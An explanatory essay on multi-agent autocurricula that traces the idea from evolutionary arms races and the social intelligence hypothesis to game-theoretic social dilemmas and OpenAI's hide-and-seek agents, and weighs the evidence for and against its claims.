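# Multi-agent autocurricula and the attempt to recreate animal social pressures in AI

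## What is a multi-agent autocurriculum, and what does it borrow from biology?

A multi-agent autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another as each adapts to the rest. The agents may be game-playing programs, simulated robots or language models, and they may compete, cooperate or do both. Leibo, Hughes and two colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the term in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) and explained it using a one-player game of Go.

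A player alone at a board of 19 by 19 points tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, which takes 72 stones and encloses the other 289 points. A player who has found this solution has nothing left to learn from the board. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, each has to work around the other's moves, and the exercise becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. All the added difficulty comes from an opponent who is also learning.

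Most programs in this field learn by reinforcement learning, which makes an agent's actions more or less likely according to a numerical reward. In Go the reward might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into actions. In self-play an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opponent improves whenever the agent does. In population training, researchers train many different agents together, often copying the successful ones and dropping the rest.

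A solitary agent that follows the policy π can expect a reward J(π). The task fixes J, so some policy is best, and learning stops once the agent has found it. With two agents, the first one's expected reward is J₁(π₁, π₂), which also depends on the second agent's policy. Each time the second agent changes π₂, the ranking of the first agent's policies may change too, and its best reply may become a poor one. Leibo and colleagues call such a change in the relative value of policies a challenge, and a sequence of challenges a curriculum. Ordinarily a teacher or an engineer chooses the sequence, but in an autocurriculum it arises from the learners' own adaptation. In *Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graepel (2020) described how each agent experiences the changing behaviour of the others as a difficult environment that keeps presenting new tasks.

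### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues wanted rival agents to create the training challenges that engineers were laboriously building by hand. They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments, so by their definition an agent that trains alone can become only as intelligent as its environments require. In the years before 2019, the usual remedy was to build more environments, such as virtual mazes, rough terrain to forage over, and tests of visual search and memory taken from psychology laboratories. Agents became proficient at many of these, but each new environment takes roughly the kind of work that goes into designing a video game, and an agent that has mastered one soon needs another. The engineering problem of producing enough interesting environments for agents to learn in is called the "problem problem".

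A reinforcement learning agent in a simulator can generate its own data indefinitely, but this usually isn't enough to keep it learning. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same research programme with Leibo again as a co-author, explains why. In a small, unchanging world, the agent settles into repeating the same actions in the same states, so it stops getting new data and its learning stagnates. In a large world, the useful behaviours are so complicated that the agent will almost never hit on one by accident, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. Some researchers add intrinsic motivation, a reward for novelty or surprise instead of for success at an outside task, but a designer must still decide in which direction the agent should explore.

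Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see a related limit for models that learn from a fixed collection of human data, however large. Their example is the double-slit experiment, the demonstration with light that helped to start quantum physics. They argue that an algorithm trained on everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted the result, so someone had to produce the new data by running the experiment.

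Living things do not seem to run out of problems in this way. Leibo and colleagues propose that this is because there are many species, each part of the others' environment, so an innovation in one changes the problem for the rest. Early photosynthesising organisms put most of the oxygen into the atmosphere, and everything that depends on oxygen evolved in that altered world. The research borrows two more specific ideas from this general picture, the evolutionary arms race and the social intelligence hypothesis.

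### Arms races

In 1973 the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, in the fossil record, a species' chance of dying out did not seem to depend on how long it had already existed (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*). If a group starts with N₀ species, the number left after time t is N(t) = N₀e^(−λt), where the extinction rate λ is constant. According to the evidence Solé reviews, modern mammals are not dying out more slowly than their distant ancestors did, which is surprising if adaptation makes species better at surviving.

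Van Valen's explanation was that other species make up much of any species' environment, and they adapt too. Prey become faster or harder to see, predators become faster or sharper-eyed, and the odds stay about the same. The idea is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that in her country you have to run as fast as you can just to stay in the same place. Biologists soon questioned whether extinction rates are constant, and some think climate and geology matter more over long periods, but the view that species are a changing part of one another's environment is more widely accepted.

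When competing animals or AI agents improve together, neither side wins more often than before. An agent's record against its current rivals therefore cannot show whether it has improved.

The standard account of the escalation is Dawkins and Krebs's *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator's, changes the selection pressure on another, such as its prey's, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result may be a runaway escalation, which they call an arms race. The pressure on the two sides can be unequal. A fox that loses the chase misses a meal, while a rabbit that loses it dies, so selection acts more strongly on rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle.

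Arms races can run between species, as when cuckoos evolve against the birds whose nests they use, or within one species, as when males compete with each other. They can be symmetric, with both sides improving at the same thing, or asymmetric, as between hunters and the hunted. Self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself, most resembles a symmetric arms race within a species.

In the biological account, escalation may not last. One lineage may drive the other to extinction, or reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a local optimum, as Dawkins and Krebs suggest happened with flowers and bees, or their adaptations may cycle endlessly. Dawkins and Krebs also did not think that most evolutionary change comes from arms races. Rivalry alone is therefore not enough reason to expect an open-ended process, one that keeps producing new and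 learnable challenges.

### The social intelligence hypothesis

An arms race need not involve any thinking. For example, cuckoo eggs can evolve to look more like the host's without either species evolving a larger brain. The social intelligence hypothesis, by contrast, is the view that the demands of living with others drove the evolution of complex cognition.

In its classic statement, *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) asks why apes can solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory when their lives in the wild seem to require nothing of the kind. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food, few if any predators and little to do except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but they learn the technique by trial and error or from one another, which doesn't take great inventiveness.

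Humphrey's answer was the difficulty of living with others. In his view, Robinson Crusoe faced many practical problems alone on his island, but his life became really difficult when Man Friday arrived. A member of a primate group gains from keeping the group together and also from outmanoeuvring the others in it. It has to act on ambiguous, short-lived evidence that its own actions keep changing. Humphrey compared this to chess, where a player must look ahead along a branching tree of moves and replies.

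The argument then leads to what Humphrey called an evolutionary "ratchet". If outwitting others brings social success, social success brings more offspring, and the ability is partly heritable, then the ability will spread. Because an animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community, the next generation faces cleverer rivals than the last one did, and the pressure continues. The process stops when intelligence can go no further or becomes a burden. Humphrey thought the second more likely, because settling social "arguments" would eventually take more time than the animals could spare. Leibo and colleagues cite this theory as an example of an autocurriculum in human evolution.

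Humphrey also said the chess comparison is imperfect, because a good chess player plays only to win, while social animals usually temper their selfishness with sympathy. By sympathy he meant a tendency to identify with a partner and to some extent adopt the partner's goals.

In 1988 the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted the early papers with a range of newer studies and gave the idea a more memorable name, Machiavellian intelligence. The name has caused some confusion, and Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, stresses that the hypothesis covers friendship, reconciliation and alliances as much as deceit, although the ultimate benefits are selfish. The hypothesis concerns lasting groups whose members know one another as individuals and treat one another accordingly. It does not predict large brains from temporary gatherings, even large ones such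 as a winter flock of finches around a grain store.

Dunbar (1998), in *The Social Brain Hypothesis*, added that large brains should evolve only where some benefit makes up for the energy they use. The adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but consumes about 20% of the body's energy intake. Dunbar proposed that in primates the benefit is social, and pointed out that species with a relatively large neocortex, the part of the brain associated with reasoning, tend to live in larger groups. Biologists still dispute the hypothesis. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, cite a meta-analysis that broadly supports it, but in their own comparison of 79 cephalopod species, brain size was associated with habitat and not with sociality.

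### Three claims

Graepel moves directly from biology to engineering, reasoning that because intelligence emerged in groups, learning agents plausibly need other agents to develop it. But how animals developed an ability does not settle what a machine needs to acquire it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also move within one argument from cheetahs and primate coalitions to game-playing programs and then human-like AI, though they are frank about the limits of each mechanism. Such arguments contain three claims, each of which could be true even if the other two were false: that social training produces capability, that it reproduces the pressures animals faced, and that it yields minds resembling animal minds.

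If training with others makes agents more capable, those agents should do better than agents that train alone with the same computing power, either on human-designed tasks or with a reward for curiosity. Their progress must be measured against something outside the group because of the Red Queen effect, in which agents that improve together may keep beating one another at the same rate. In games, the outside measure can be human experts or a fixed set of opponents. For broader abilities, it is transfer, an agent's ability to use what it learned in one task in a new one. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to use boxes and ramps as tools, but striking behaviour in the training world does not by itself show how well a skill will transfer to other tasks.

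Whether training reproduces the pressures that animals faced depends on the set-up, and can't be judged from how well the agents play. Byrne's account requires long association, recognition of individuals and a memory of who has helped whom. Humphrey's requires rivals who are also needed as partners, and Dunbar's requires a brain that uses a lot of energy. Two copies of a Go program in a zero-sum game meet none of these conditions, yet they can still become very good at Go. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish "collective living", in which individuals affect one another anonymously, from social relationships, in which identity matters. They place arms races under collective living. Much of what is called social training may therefore involve very little that a primatologist would call social.

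Researchers could also vary conditions such as the size of a group, or whether its members can recognise one another, and see whether the agents' abilities change as the hypothesis predicts. Humphrey's postscript calls for a similar laboratory test of social skill in animals, in which the subject can reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that its own behaviour keeps changing. He suggested that the subject's partner might be a "social robot" run from a computer. However, if diet or habitat did more than social life to enlarge primate brains, a simulation could reproduce the social pressures accurately and still leave out a more important cause.

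Evidence for the claim about minds has to concern how the agents produce their behavior and what motivates it. Similar behavior is a poor guide to similar minds, even among animals. Byrne argues that good perception, a good memory and rapid learning can account for most social complexity in animals, including most recorded cases of deception, without one animal representing what another is thinking. An agent that appears to bluff may also be doing so without representing what the other agent is thinking. Researchers could test this better by putting the agent in a situation where a learned habit and a grasp of the other agent's view lead to different actions, or by looking inside the network for some representation of what the other agent knows.

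Motives need separate tests, such as whether an agent still seeks out a former partner when doing so no longer brings any reward. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would. Animals rely on inherited bonding systems when they face social dilemmas, situations in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In mammals, surges of the hormone oxytocin during birth and nursing trigger the release of dopamine and natural opioids, which help mother and offspring bond. Pair bonds and friendships draw on the same chemistry. An agent that begins as a randomly initialised network has nothing comparable unless its designers build it in.

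## How are rivals and partners supposed to teach one another?

An agent that plays with others must learn both a strategy, such as whether to share a resource or fight for it, and the sequence of small actions that carries the strategy out. Leibo and colleagues call the second an implementation policy. The payoff tables of game theory leave it out because their players simply pick "cooperate" or "defect". A program that moves one square at a time has to learn to aim, dodge or wait for a partner while it is still finding out which strategy earns more reward.

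In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in two small grid worlds. In Gathering, an agent earns a point for each apple and can fire a beam at its rival. Two hits remove the rival for a while, which earns the shooter no points directly but leaves it all the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. The researchers matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones, and lone hunters with pack hunters, and recorded the average rewards in payoff tables. Both games could produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

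Yet when the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents fought more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. Fighting is the harder skill in Gathering because it requires aiming at a moving rival, while picking apples hardly depends on anyone else. In Wolfpack, hunting together is the harder skill. Learners can therefore become more cooperative in one situation and less cooperative in another with the same payoffs, depending on which strategy is harder to carry out.

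### When a rival changes strategy

Suppose two agents divide three apples a day. The row player can stay at its own tree or raid its neighbour's, and the column player can idle or guard its tree. Each cell lists the row player's apples first.

| | Column player idles | Column player guards |
|---|---|---|
| Row player stays at home | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Row player raids | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

While the row player stays at home, the column player gets two apples whatever it does, so it has no incentive to learn to guard. Once the row player discovers raiding, the column player gets two apples only if it guards, and none if it idles. Leibo and colleagues compare this change to a flat landscape becoming hilly.

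Guarding also takes skill. Let x be the chance that an attempt to guard succeeds, and let a failed attempt save no apples. Before the raids, the column player's reward was 2 for any value of x. Now its expected reward is 2x, so every improvement in guarding raises it. Practice that raises x from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the reward from 0.2 to 1.8 apples a day. The column player ends with slightly less than it had at the start, but it has learned to guard. The row player, which for a time got three apples a day, now gets 1.2 and would gain from a new way of raiding, which would in turn give the column player a new problem to solve.

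Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation. Reinforcement learning usually involves a trade-off between repeating the best known action and trying others that may be better. The column player explores without this trade-off, because it always does what seems best, and that changes when its neighbour changes. The change can also be a new opportunity, as when animals reach an uninhabited island and can forage in ways that competitors on the mainland made useless. Either kind of change may move a learner away from a local optimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves although better ones exist.

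The same arithmetic shows that a rival's new strategy creates the need for a skill but doesn't supply the first successful attempt. If x starts at practically zero, the column player almost never succeeds at guarding and has little success to build on. Self-play reduces this difficulty by matching an agent with opponents of about its own strength, so that each new demand should be a small step from what it can already do. Even so, rivalry may be better at directing random search than at replacing it. The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack chose all their actions at random when training began and still chose one in ten that way at the end.

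This kind of teaching doesn't require either agent to understand the other, and an arms race of skills can develop without either knowing it. In the 2017 experiments, each agent treated its partner as part of the environment, and the partner's learning affected the agent only by slowly changing the results of the agent's own actions.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) makes a strong claim for such training. In theory, innovation could grow without bound, limited only by the strategies the environment allows and the agents' capacity to learn. The apple tree example shows how restrictive the first limit can be. If raiding is the only strategy left to discover, agents have nothing more to learn once x reaches 1. If the available strategies beat one another in a circle, agents return to ones they have already learned.

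### Challenges from inside a group

Leibo and colleagues call the raider an exogenous challenge because it comes from outside the learner. Their theory also covers learners made up of smaller learners, such as a body made of cells or a society made of people. These face endogenous challenges, which come from within, and have to find ways to hold together. For example, cancer cells multiply at the body's expense, and workers in some insect colonies lay their own eggs instead of raising the queen's.

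Their main example is a resource that many people share, such as a fishery. Suppose ten people fish the same bay. A day of overfishing brings a fisher 5 extra units of fish but reduces future catches by 10, a loss the ten share equally. The fisher gains 5 and loses 1, so overfishing benefits the fisher, although the group loses 5 overall. If all ten do it, each gains 5 and loses 10.

Exploration by exploitation leads to overfishing here, because each fisher follows the reward. A fisher who stops alone gives up 4 units and hardly helps the stock. Leibo and colleagues accept that no individual innovation can meet this challenge, because a critical share of the fishers must change together. They suggest that competition between groups could push a group towards a solution. Ant colonies with less internal conflict do better against other colonies, which tends to align their members' interests.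 Cooperation within a group then depends partly on competition between groups, though they list it as an open question whether such competition really aligns the members' interests.

A group that does escape may do so through an institution, meaning a system of rules, norms or beliefs. In the bay, a fine of 6 for each day of overfishing turns a gain of 4 into a loss of 2. But someone has to watch the water and confront offenders. If that costs 3 and prevents one day of overfishing, the enforcer gets back only 1, while neighbours who stay home also get 1 and pay nothing. Everyone would rather leave the job to someone else, which economists call the second-order free rider problem. The group could punish those who don't help with enforcement, but someone would have to pay for that too, so the same problem recurs.

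Leibo and colleagues conclude that social dilemmas have a "no-free lunch" property, meaning that once a group resolves one, another appears elsewhere. They think these successive dilemmas can grow steadily in scope and complexity. If so, cooperation would produce an autocurriculum just as competition does.

### Does every solved dilemma create another?

Sometimes enforcement pays for itself. If one confrontation in the bay deterred four days of overfishing, the enforcer would get back 4 for an outlay of 3. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, worked out the general condition for groups that meet repeatedly. Let p be the cost of punishing, q the loss it inflicts, c the net cost of one cooperative act and b the benefit of that act to each other member. An offender who would rather cooperate than go on losing q will perform about q/c extra cooperative acts, each worth b to the punisher.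 Punishing is then in the punisher's own interest if

qb/c > p.

In a typical laboratory game, three people contribute to a pool that the experimenter doubles, and a punisher pays 1 to take 3 from someone else. Each unit contributed gives every player 0.67 (b) and costs the contributor 0.33 after their own share is counted (c), so each unit spent on punishment returns 6.

The calculation assumes that offenders respond to punishment and that enough rounds remain for them to make up for it. If one punisher is enough to make an offender cooperate, the others can still leave the punishing to that one. Roberts finds that punishers and free riders then settle into a stable mixture. For one realistic set of values, about two-thirds of the group punish.

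Leibo and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They grant that enforcement can take little effort where offences are easy to see, but reply that many real commons are hard to monitor. The inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey is a good test, because it had a serious conflict and its rules now take very little effort to enforce. Ostrom (1990), a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, reports that by the early 1970s its roughly 100 fishers were quarrelling over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the local cooperative began to experiment with a lottery. Each September the fishers draw lots for named sites, spaced so that one net does not block the fish from the next. Until January, while the fish migrate west, each boat moves one site east every day. When the fish turn back in January, the boats reverse direction too, which gives everyone an equal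 chance at the stock. According to a case file in the SES Library, a university collection, when there are more fishers than sites, some draw blanks and rest or mend nets until their turn.

The fishers enforce the rotation themselves, so nobody has to pay a guard. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site arrives early and will find any cheat already there, and the others support the claim because they want the same protection when their turn comes. *Community-level natural resource management institutions* (Kaivanto, 2018) shows why the rotation matters. Suppose that one site yields 14 and another 6, and two boats at the same site split the catch. If a lottery assigned sites for the whole season, a fisher with the poorer site would earn 6 by staying and 7 by moving to the better one, so the arrangement would break down. Rotation gives everyone a turn at both sites, and a cheat who stays at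 the better one wrongs a different neighbour each day.

Solving the dilemma in Alanya therefore left no comparable dilemma behind, though this claim needs qualifying. The system took more than a decade of trial and error to develop, and the fishers lodge the agreement with the mayor and the local police. The rules allot fishing places but don't limit the total catch, so they address the fighting more directly than depletion. Kaivanto also notes that large offshore sites would be expensive to monitor, which is the situation Leibo and colleagues had in mind.

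Even where guards are necessary, the chain of guards need not be endless. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz imagined three guards in a circle. The second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third as well as the treasure. Voters can close the chain too, since the police protect voters, officials supervise the police, and voters can remove the officials. The circle works only if being watched keeps the guards honest, and it fails if all three agree to share the treasure.

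*Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which enforcement produced high cooperation in some groups and created a new problem in others. Five followers decided whether to contribute to a common pool and whether to give tokens to a leader, who could spend them on punishment or keep them. Of the 27 groups, 8 reached high cooperation, compared with none of 18 groups whose leaders received their tokens from outside. Cooperation succeeded under leaders who punished both followers who didn't contribute to the pool and followers who didn't pay the leader. But five leaders ran a kind of protection racket, punishing only followers who didn't pay them. Contributions to the pool were lower in these groups, and the leaders earned far more than their followers.

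Success can also weaken an institution that enforces cooperation. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) points out that once everyone cooperates, nobody can tell who would punish offenders, so willingness to punish may fade unnoticed until offenders return. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) notes that a fund members pay into beforehand avoids this problem, because it exposes those who don't pay even when there is nobody to punish. In the pool-punishment treatment of *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, however, punishing people who failed to support enforcement reduced efficiency even though it raised cooperation.

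The no-free-lunch claim is too strong as a universal rule, though it describes a common difficulty when offences are hard to see. Leibo and colleagues themselves ask whether anyone can state it formally and what experiment would refute it. A sequence of dilemmas may also teach agents little. The question of who watches the watchmen is the same at every level, so a group that has answered it once, with elections or a circle of guards who watch one another, may be able to reuse the answer. Agents would keep learning only if each new dilemma required something that the last solution did not.

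### Why only humans?

Predators and prey, or rival monkeys, also set one another problems, so autocurricula alone cannot explain why only humans went on to build cities and spacecraft. Leibo and colleagues recognized this problem and noted that the challenges may repeat in cycles, with each generation relearning what an earlier one forgot. They propose that human innovations accumulate because our cultural memory is unusually long. They describe two feedback loops, each joining a source of new challenges to a ratchet that preserves the solutions.

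The first is cumulative culture. As a population grows, more people compete for the same resources, which leads some of them to innovate. Because humans copy one another accurately, a useful innovation spreads, more people survive, and the population grows again. A technique is also less likely to be lost in a large group, which will probably have more than one person who has mastered it and can pass it on. The cycle can continue until the population reaches the limit its environment can support, unless a further innovation raises that limit.

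The second loop, self-domestication, starts when a larger population threatens cooperation by creating more opportunities to break norms, including by hot-tempered violence, especially among young men. Small societies have often responded by jointly killing the worst offenders, and over many generations this would make the inherited tendency to such violence rarer. People could then tolerate strangers more easily, which may have favoured better communication and eventually language. Language makes it easier to coordinate punishment and to pass on accurate gossip about who deserves it. Leibo and colleagues think this loop might accumulate institutions indefinitely.

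They offer both loops as possibilities, but if they are right, rivalry is only half of what made humans inventive, and agents that only compete would lack the other half. Self-play programs that also train against a store of old opponents have a rudimentary memory of this kind, but it preserves opponents to practise against rather than techniques that others can take up and improve, as human culture does. In 2019, Leibo and colleagues also left open the question of how to create either loop in a computer.

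### A shortage of new data

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues recast the argument in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2023. They begin with a shortage of new data, rather than the shortage of problems that opened the 2019 paper. Large models may use up the data people have produced faster than people can add to it. Training a model on its own output doesn't easily solve this, because naive versions tend to lose the rare cases, making the data poorer with each round. Other agents can help, because their changing behaviour alters what each learner encounters. The goal is "compounding innovation", in which using one innovation generates the experience that makes the next one possible.

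They look for the missing data in three kinds of social life and find a limit in each. The first, anonymous collective living, includes population pressure as well as arms races. Population pressure rewards those who find unused resources, and it has inspired training methods in which successful groups of agents grow. But this kind of competition often keeps agents from reaching cooperative solutions, and in two-player zero-sum games the variety of strategies shrinks as players become more skilled.

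In social relationships, the second source, individuals form alliances and copy successful companions. Reciprocity makes cheating worthwhile, which makes detecting it worthwhile, and so on. Copying spreads innovations but does not create them. Where inventing puts individuals at a disadvantage, imitators may even displace inventors, until little is left worth copying.

The third source is what biologists call major evolutionary transitions, in which separate units combine into a larger one, as cells did in forming bodies. The larger unit can shape the experience of its parts so that they specialise and cooperate. The parts then tend to become simpler, because simple parts are easier to control. Some specialised castes of social insects, for instance, have reduced brains. A transition may therefore end up limiting the novelty it first made possible. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think human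 culture has so far avoided this, because language lets people coordinate while still moving freely between overlapping groups.

They write that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation" and that each of the mechanisms had brought only partial success. They propose combining all of them, building in some parts, such as curiosity or a module for social learning, and letting others emerge. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the partial success of each mechanism alone is weak evidence that the combination would work.

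More recent work shows that even learning from peers, on its own, can be hard to get right. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) compared populations of language-model agents that could learn from their peers with populations of solo learners on a task of choosing repeatedly among options with different rewards. The social groups tended to settle on fewer options, and some of their agents often failed to complete a choice. The researchers tried a separate remedy for each problem. One remedy raised the rate of completed choices among agents running the model Qwen by about 20 percentage points, but neither made the social learners reliably better than solo learners given the same help. The social learners still had difficulty weighing what they had heard from their peers against what they had found out for themselves.

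## What did the hide-and-seek agents learn, and under what conditions?

Six months after Leibo and colleagues introduced the term autocurriculum, researchers at OpenAI reported what became its best-known example. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six strategies, most of which countered the other team's previous one. From the second strategy onwards, the agents used objects as tools or kept them from the other team.

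### The game

The agents play on a flat floor in a physics simulator, with one to three agents on each team. The floor has randomly placed walls and rooms, as well as boxes and ramps that the agents can move. An agent can push itself along the floor, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Grabbing and locking are each a single yes-or-no action. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

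Each agent receives the positions of the objects and agents in its line of sight, and distance readings from sensors all around it, rather than images. It acts on its own observations and memory.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see even one of them. The seekers receive the opposite. If the hiders stay out of sight for h steps, each of them therefore earns

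h − (144 − h) = 2h − 144,

and each seeker earns the negative of that. Apart from a penalty for straying too far from the play area, the game is zero-sum between the teams. Within a team the agents share every gain and loss, so they face no social dilemma.

This formula does not include boxes or ramps, so a hider gains from moving a box only if its team then stays out of sight for longer.

### Six stages

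Baker and colleagues give the number of games for the first five stages. The number for the last stage comes from the Quanta Magazine article *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which drew on interviews with the researchers.

| Stage | Who changed | What they learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both teams | To flee and to pursue | From the start |
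| Fort building | Hiders | To move boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | To push a ramp to the fort and climb in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | To take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | To ride on top of a box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | To lock every box before building | About 458 million |

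The scoring explains why one stage led to the next. While the hiders only run, seekers gain by getting better at chasing and searching. Once the hiders can finish a closed fort during the preparation phase, they earn the full reward of 144 however well the seekers chase. The seekers can then gain only by finding a way over the wall. In the apple tree example, guarding likewise became worth learning only after the neighbour began to raid.

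The time between stages varied widely. The seekers needed about 75 million games to learn to use a ramp to get into the hiders' fort, while the hiders needed about 10 million to learn to keep ramps away from them. This is probably because a seeker gets no credit for bringing a ramp halfway. It has to push the ramp to the right wall, climb it and drop inside before it sees anyone. The hiders already knew how to drag and lock other objects and only had to do the same with ramps.

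The researchers expected no new strategies after ramp defence, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. Some 270 million games later, the seekers began dragging a box to the edge of the arena, where the locked ramps stood. They climbed a ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator lets them do so even when they aren't standing on the floor. If an agent is gripping the box beneath it, the box moves too. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes first, including those they did not need for the shelter.

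Because of the Red Queen effect, the rewards alone would not have revealed this sequence, as OpenAI noted in its account of the work. Measuring how far the agents move the boxes and ramps, and how many they lock, reveals more, but someone must decide in advance what to measure.

### What the result depended on

With the standard settings, the agents took 31.7 billion time steps, or about 132 million games, to reach ramp defence. The computers played these games in 34 hours, but a person playing 100 games a day would need about 3,600 years. After ramp defence, the agents needed roughly another two and a half times that number of games to reach the last stage.

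Batch size, the amount of play the program collects before each adjustment of the policy, also mattered. The agents never reached ramp defence in the number of games allowed with the two smallest batches OpenAI tried, labelled 8,000 and 16,000. They did with batches of 32,000 or more, and increasing the size further shortened the elapsed training time but did not greatly reduce the number of games needed. Successful uses of a ramp are rare at first, so one plausible guess is that a small batch may contain too few of them to stand out from chance.

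Other researchers have reproduced the first four stages. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for spreading reinforcement learning over thousands of processors, reports a reproduction with the same arena, network and training settings. Its agents reached the fourth stage, ramp locking, up to five times faster than OpenAI's. Each batch held 320,000 steps of play, and none of the other training systems the researchers tried could handle that scale or reproduce the result. The first four stages are therefore not just an accident of one laboratory's software, but for years few groups had the equipment to check them.

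Simulating the game has since become much faster. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it to run thousands of matches at once on a single consumer graphics card, simulating 1.9 million steps a second. Projecting from measured speed rather than a completed training run, they estimated that the full sequence, about 115 billion steps, would take around a day and a half on that card, with the first forts and ramps appearing in under four hours.

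During training, but not during play, the agents also had the help of a critic, a second network that predicted how much reward would follow from the current situation. Training made the chosen actions more likely when the actual reward exceeded this prediction and less likely when it fell short. Baker and colleagues gave the critic information about the whole arena, including objects and opponents hidden from the agent.

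For example, if the hiders average 80 points in the half of games that begin with the ramps within easy reach, and 20 in the rest, a critic without information about the ramps predicts 50 every time. When a clever move in a hard game raises the hiders' score from 20 to 30, the program counts it as a failure by 20 points and discourages it. With information about the ramps, the critic would predict 20, and the same move would count as a success. Such errors average out over enough games, but they slow the learning. The full critic also has information that no animal has when it learns, such as where everyone is hiding. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agent itself could see, training stopped at stage three.

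Finally, the arena had to vary. In the full game, the number of agents and boxes, their starting places and the room layout change from one game to the next. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues removed this variation step by step, and the number of stages fell from six to two. In a fixed room with the same few objects, the hiders can presumably get by with one memorised routine, which may leave the seekers no opening. Leibo and colleagues hoped that rivals would spare engineers the work of inventing training problems, but in hide-and-seek, rivalry produced the sequence of strategies only in an arena that engineers had deliberately varied.

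However, not every stage requires variation. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a much simpler version with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room with a door, and its agents went through the first four stages. They needed half as much play as agents trained by ordinary self-play, because the program often started a game from a situation that had come up before instead of from the beginning.

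Chen and colleagues use a variant of rock-paper-scissors to explain the advantage of choosing where practice games start. One player earns a point only by winning n rounds in a row, and the game ends at the first round this player fails to win. Against a competent opponent the chance of success is 1/3ⁿ, so for ten rounds the player earns the point about once in 59,000 games. If the program starts at the last round, learns its value, and then moves back one round at a time, the practice it needs grows only in proportion to n. In hide-and-seek, their program favours starting positions whose estimated value is changing quickly or is still uncertain. While the hiders are learning to build forts, for example, it often places them inside the room, where they only need to close the door with the box. A good curriculum therefore involves more than an opponent of the right strength, because self-play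 alone starts every game from the beginning and the learner spends much of its practice in situations from which it learns little.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) trained agents for much less time in a looser replication, *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. They let their agents fly, which made ramps pointless, so they left ramps out. Their hiders learned to close off rooms, but they were rewarded for each door or window they blocked and trained on a sequence of four levels that the researchers had designed. After 3.3 million steps without the levels, the hiders had learned only to run away. That is weak evidence against self-play, because OpenAI's agents had played 25 million games, or about 6 billion steps, before they built forts. Kamal and colleagues also claim that their hiders learned shelter building about ten times sooner than OpenAI's,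 but the claim fails because they compare their own count of steps with OpenAI's count of games.

### Competition or curiosity?

Baker and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn to build things without any opponents, through intrinsic motivation. They used count-based exploration, which counts an agent's visits to each state and rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The usual bonus for a state visited N times is 1/√N, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

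The agents' behavior then depends on what counts as a state. At first the researchers included only the positions of the boxes on the floor, so the agents could earn the bonus only by moving boxes to new places. They moved the boxes with no apparent purpose and built no shelters. When the state included everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they handled the objects even less meaningfully. A large state can be new in far more ways, most of which have nothing to do with boxes, so an agent can earn the bonus by turning around in an empty corner.

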